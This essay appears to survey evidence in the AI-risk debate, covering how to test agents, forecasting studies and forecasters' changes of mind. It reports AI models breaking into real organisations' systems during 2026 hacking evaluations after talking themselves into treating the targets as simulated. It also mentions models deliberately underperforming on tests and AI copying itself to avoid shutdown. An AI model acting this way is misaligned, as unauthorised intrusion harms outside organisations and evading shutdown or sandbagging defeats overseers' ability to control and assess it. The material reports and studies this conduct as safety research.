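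Testers could instead present a fake opportunity that the agent takes to be real. This would be both safe and informative, and researchers already do it when they invent scenarios for today's models. The dilemma therefore assumes that the agent can detect fake opportunities better than its testers can disguise them. Testers can measure that ability too, by asking models to sort real records from invented ones, although a model could deliberately do badly at this.

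Cohen and colleagues' argument is also mainly about motive. Developers can learn whether a model is able to find flaws in software without giving it a chance to take over the world, provided it tries to find them. The argument is therefore compatible with measuring capability in general, but it implies that good behaviour in a test stops being evidence above some level of capability. People would have to find that level using weaker systems.

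### Anthropic's incidents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth that the search had missed.

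All four happened during exercises in which a model had to hack a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had left the model connected to the internet.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one | Recognised the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
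| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then got into a security company's database | Considered that the internet might be real, decided it was simulated and carried on |
| An internal research model | Broke into systems that had nothing to do with the exercise | Decided at first that they were simulated, later recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

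The incidents show that these models can hack real targets as well as practice ones, and that they can stay on course through long tasks, since the runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions. But in the three incidents it described then, the models used basic techniques against weak defences, such as poor passwords, so the break-ins are not evidence that they could enter a well-protected system.

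Barnett and colleagues could cite these cases as examples of their middle period, since the AIs were strong enough to do harm but too weak to be decisive, and the developer found the problem and changed its tests. But Anthropic's tests before release hadn't shown that its models would behave this badly. The fourth incident took place in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August although it had the transcript all along, so a capability can go unnoticed for months even when the developer has evidence of it.

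The models' motives were much harder to establish. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they were in a simulation. In its later assessment, it regretted basing such strong claims about the models' beliefs on what they said. It now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way and were reckless in pursuit of their task.

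Anthropic reached this view partly by experiment. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic also reran the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, with added signs that the internet was real. In 88% of these reruns, the model said the target might be real, compared with about 11% without the added signs, but it went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time either way.

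An honest mistake should have become rarer as the evidence against it grew, so these results count against Anthropic's first explanation. They don't support the opposite extreme either. When the added text stated outright that a target was on the public internet, the model never continued its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative. Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated, tried to conceal what they had done, or had any goal beyond the exercise. Its interpretability tools suggested that Mythos 5 may have had doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic considers that evidence weak.

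The faulty set-up can't be the whole explanation. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions online (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident to test whether newer models behaved better. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic therefore can't be sure how they would treat real targets, and can't test this directly without putting real targets at risk.

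## What evidence would change the disputants' estimates

A test can help settle the dispute over AI risk only if its result would change somebody's estimate. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about the risk to look for such tests. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents try to agree beforehand on what would count as evidence. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025.

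The institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. It also recruited eleven concerned people, mostly AI safety researchers, whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years in which the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

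Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read, argued on a forum, and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention AI had begun to get from governments and the public. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap.

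The sceptics and the concerned participants also mostly agreed that very capable AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic answered 2450 and the median concerned participant answered 2045. The sceptics accepted a fairly strong capability assumption but doubted that such an AI would soon dominate the world.

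The definition of catastrophe also leaves out futures in which people survive but are disempowered, so the 20% is not an estimate of disempowerment, which might be much more likely. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

### How far a question should move someone

The institute and the participants proposed about 250 questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. They wanted the questions whose answers would change people's estimates most on average, so a question about an event that would alarm everyone but almost certainly won't happen scores badly.

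Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. The weighted average of the two has to equal her present estimate:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

If the average were higher, she would already have reason to raise her estimate. The answer will change her estimate by 5.6 percentage points on average.

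The institute preferred a logarithmic measure, because it considered a change from 0.1% to 0.2% more significant than one from 15% to 18%. A person's uncertainty about an event with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀(1 − p)

H, the measure of uncertainty, is zero when p is 0 or 100% and largest at 50%. A question's value is the amount by which its answer should reduce H on average. Alice's H is 0.2173 now and should average 0.2128 once she learns the answer to her question, so the question's value is 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.2173. Alice's question has about 2% of that value, and it is about as good as the questions that the concerned group found most informative.

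### The best question they found

The question expected to bring the two sides closest together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation would conclude, by 31 December 2030, that leading AI models could do three things: devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". It was the best available question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues work through one pair, under invented names:

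| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Their two forecasts combined give about a 22% chance that the answer is yes. Weighting the last two gaps by the chances of yes and no gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point smaller than today's. On the institute's logarithmic measure, learning the answer should close 5.35% of their disagreement.

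A yes would increase the disagreement between Yael and Blake, because it would make Yael much more worried but barely affect Blake. They can expect to agree more only because a no is more likely and would reassure Yael.

The question still seems open, since nobody can answer no until the deadline, though a yes could come earlier. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are relevant, but getting into an outside system is not the same as acquiring resources and continuing to run there. METR's November reports, on task length and on the speed of research at Anthropic, are about other abilities.

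The disputants could still disagree about what a yes meant. One sceptic pointed out that a model might have the three abilities "only barely", and that the finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Some concerned participants said a yes would make them less worried, because it would show that evaluators had caught the danger in time.

### Both positions are hard to test soon

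The expected effects are so small partly because of arithmetic. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% probability can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if METR reached that conclusion, but thought there was only a 1% chance that it would. Sceptics can therefore be willing to change their estimates substantially in response to evidence they don't expect to see.

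The concerned group's estimates had more room to move, but the group didn't find a decisive question either. Rosenberg and colleagues identified the best question for each person separately. For the median concerned participant, the answer was worth 5.3% as much as knowing the outcome for certain, and for the median sceptic it was worth 9.5%. Critics who call the case for catastrophe untestable are right that little evidence due by 2030 would change its supporters' minds much, but the same is true of those who argue for safety. Most of the period up to 2100 comes after 2030, so either side can learn only a limited amount from what happens before then.

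Some advances in AI capability, such as solving novel mathematical problems, would do little to narrow this dispute. The median sceptic gave that advance a 20% chance by 2030 and the median concerned participant 10%, which look low after AI's results in 2026. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't. The median sceptic expected to put it at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. These were ten-minute forecasts, and people may react differently to a real event than to an imagined one. But if the participants predicted their own reactions correctly, the results in mathematics should have left the gap almost as wide as before.

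For each side, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Sceptics would pay more attention to other superforecasters. This can be reasonable, because a change of mind by someone whose judgment you trust suggests that they have seen new evidence, but it doesn't specify what that evidence would be.

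Paul Christiano, one of the five researchers, now sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. That estimate is conditional, so it doesn't answer the institute's question, but it gives no sign that he has become less worried.

The superforecasters' recent record on AI counts somewhat against the sceptics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts and Todd had also underestimated it. This is a reason to give less weight to superforecasters on the speed of progress, but a weaker reason to distrust their 0.12% estimate, which also depends on how hard it would be to kill everyone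 and how well society would respond.

### Where podcast guests part ways

Twenty-two recruits may not be typical of the wider debate. *Why They Disagree*, which Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong revised in September 2026, covers many more people by analysing what guests said about AI on 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. It works in four steps:

1. Language models summarise each guest's remarks on AI's risks and effects. They extract the conclusions and the premises behind them, including premises the guest left unstated.
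2. The models label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment.
3. They pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and ask whether one person could hold both.
4. If not, they look for the premises that clash, and separate the root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were resolved.

The first step produced 1,943 conclusions, 209 of them about existential risk. Those 209 gave 9,182 pairs, of which 82% conflicted, compared with 37% of pairs about jobs and 26% about human relationships. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk are therefore mostly answering the same question, which isn't always true in the other two debates.

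On existential risk, causal claims made up 40% of the root disagreements, forecasts 26%, factual claims 19% and value judgments 11%. Factual claims were a much larger share of the premises, at 39%. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up and whether friendly AIs could undo the damage done by a rogue one.

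The result is encouraging in one way, because evidence can test forecasts and causal claims more easily than values. It fits the institute's study, in which the two sides also differed mainly in what they expected to happen. But the evidence needed to settle a forecast may not arrive for decades.

Fridman chose his guests, and many of them build AI for a living, so they are not a random sample of experts. The 9,182 pairs are also less evidence than they seem, because they all come from 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Koçak and colleagues allow for this in their margins of error.

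The use of language models raises further doubts. For 76% of conclusions, the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker hadn't stated. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation, but they compared the chains with summaries also written by language models. They didn't check how the models classified the disagreements.

When the models compared Andreessen with Yudkowsky, they labelled the question of whether arguments for existential risk have testable content as a disagreement about facts, but it is a disagreement about what counts as evidence. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't separate the two, so the study may understate how often people disagree about what counts as evidence.

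### Recorded changes of mind

People can easily forget what they said would change their minds. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed to panic once AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematical problems. Both have now happened, and Aaronson complains that people keep replacing the test. The complaint would be stronger if Aaronson named who had accepted the old test and when, because anyone who never wrote it down can deny having accepted it.

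On 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reported a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

Some of Patel's reasons concern AI's growing role in AI research. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from spending about $1,000 a day on them to more than $7,000 over the summer. These figures measure how much researchers use AI, but not how much it helps them.

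The main reason was mathematics, where models in 2026 connected ideas from different fields to discover something. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Anthropic's chief executive why models that knew so much never did this. Patel accepts that they are still poor at asking deep questions, but argues that this matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work, even without a beautiful theory. Persistence and wide knowledge should therefore go further there than in mathematics.

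Ideas in AI research are harder to check than proofs, because a company may have to train a large model to find out whether a new method works at that scale. That limits how many ideas an AI could test, even if it ran without stopping.

Patel had been hard to persuade. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later, Patel recalled arguing for a year and a half that models were less productive because they learned poorly on the job. But the new forecast concerns only the capability premise.

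George Hotz, who founded the driver-assistance company comma, moved the other way. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he writes that reading Yudkowsky convinced him that AI would rapidly improve itself, but that trying to make hardware changed his mind. He says that parts arrive late or broken, a chip takes three months to make, and intelligence doesn't make cargo ships faster. He concludes that "you cannot take over the world with tokens," but gives no date by which this could be tested. A version that could be checked sooner would be that no AI-run factory will cut the time to make a chip from three months to one before 2030.

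### Dates and thresholds

On 27 November, Patel (2026) published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, one of the three critics from Mechanize, who now works at Google DeepMind. Patel summarises Erdil as giving about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, though Erdil himself said "10-20%" over the next three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil doubts that AIs could keep making large improvements with a fixed supply of computers and data.

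| Forecast | Deadline | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Patel: AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | 2030 | One field in which the best people are still better |
| Erdil: AI that can beat any video game on Steam, an online shop | End of 2027 | One game that no AI can beat |
| Erdil: robots under AI control do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed | End of 2027 | A timed comparison that the robots clearly lose |
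| Erdil: full automation, with a median date of 2040 | None | Very early or very late arrival, though only weakly |

The two predictions for 2027 are the easiest to check, although somebody would still have to decide how many attempts the AI gets and what it means to beat a game that has no ending. Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is much harder to refute, because it means even odds that full automation will come later.

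Readers also need to know whether a forecaster's date is the most likely year or the median. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, depicts the arrival of superhuman AI. That November, they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and their median dates were somewhat later. If 2027 passes without such an AI, that will count against their forecast less than the title suggests.

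Erdil puts the chance of the explosion happening by the end of 2028 at 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. If it hasn't happened by then, the odds will shift towards Erdil's view by a factor of at least 1.6 (80% divided by 50%). If it has, they will shift towards Kokotajlo's by a factor of at least 2.5. Taking Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%, someone who began undecided between them would end up about 62% confident in Erdil's view if there was no explosion, or about 71% confident in Kokotajlo's if there was. Neither result would settle their other main disagreement, about how well such AIs would treat people and whether the good behaviour of most current models is any guide.
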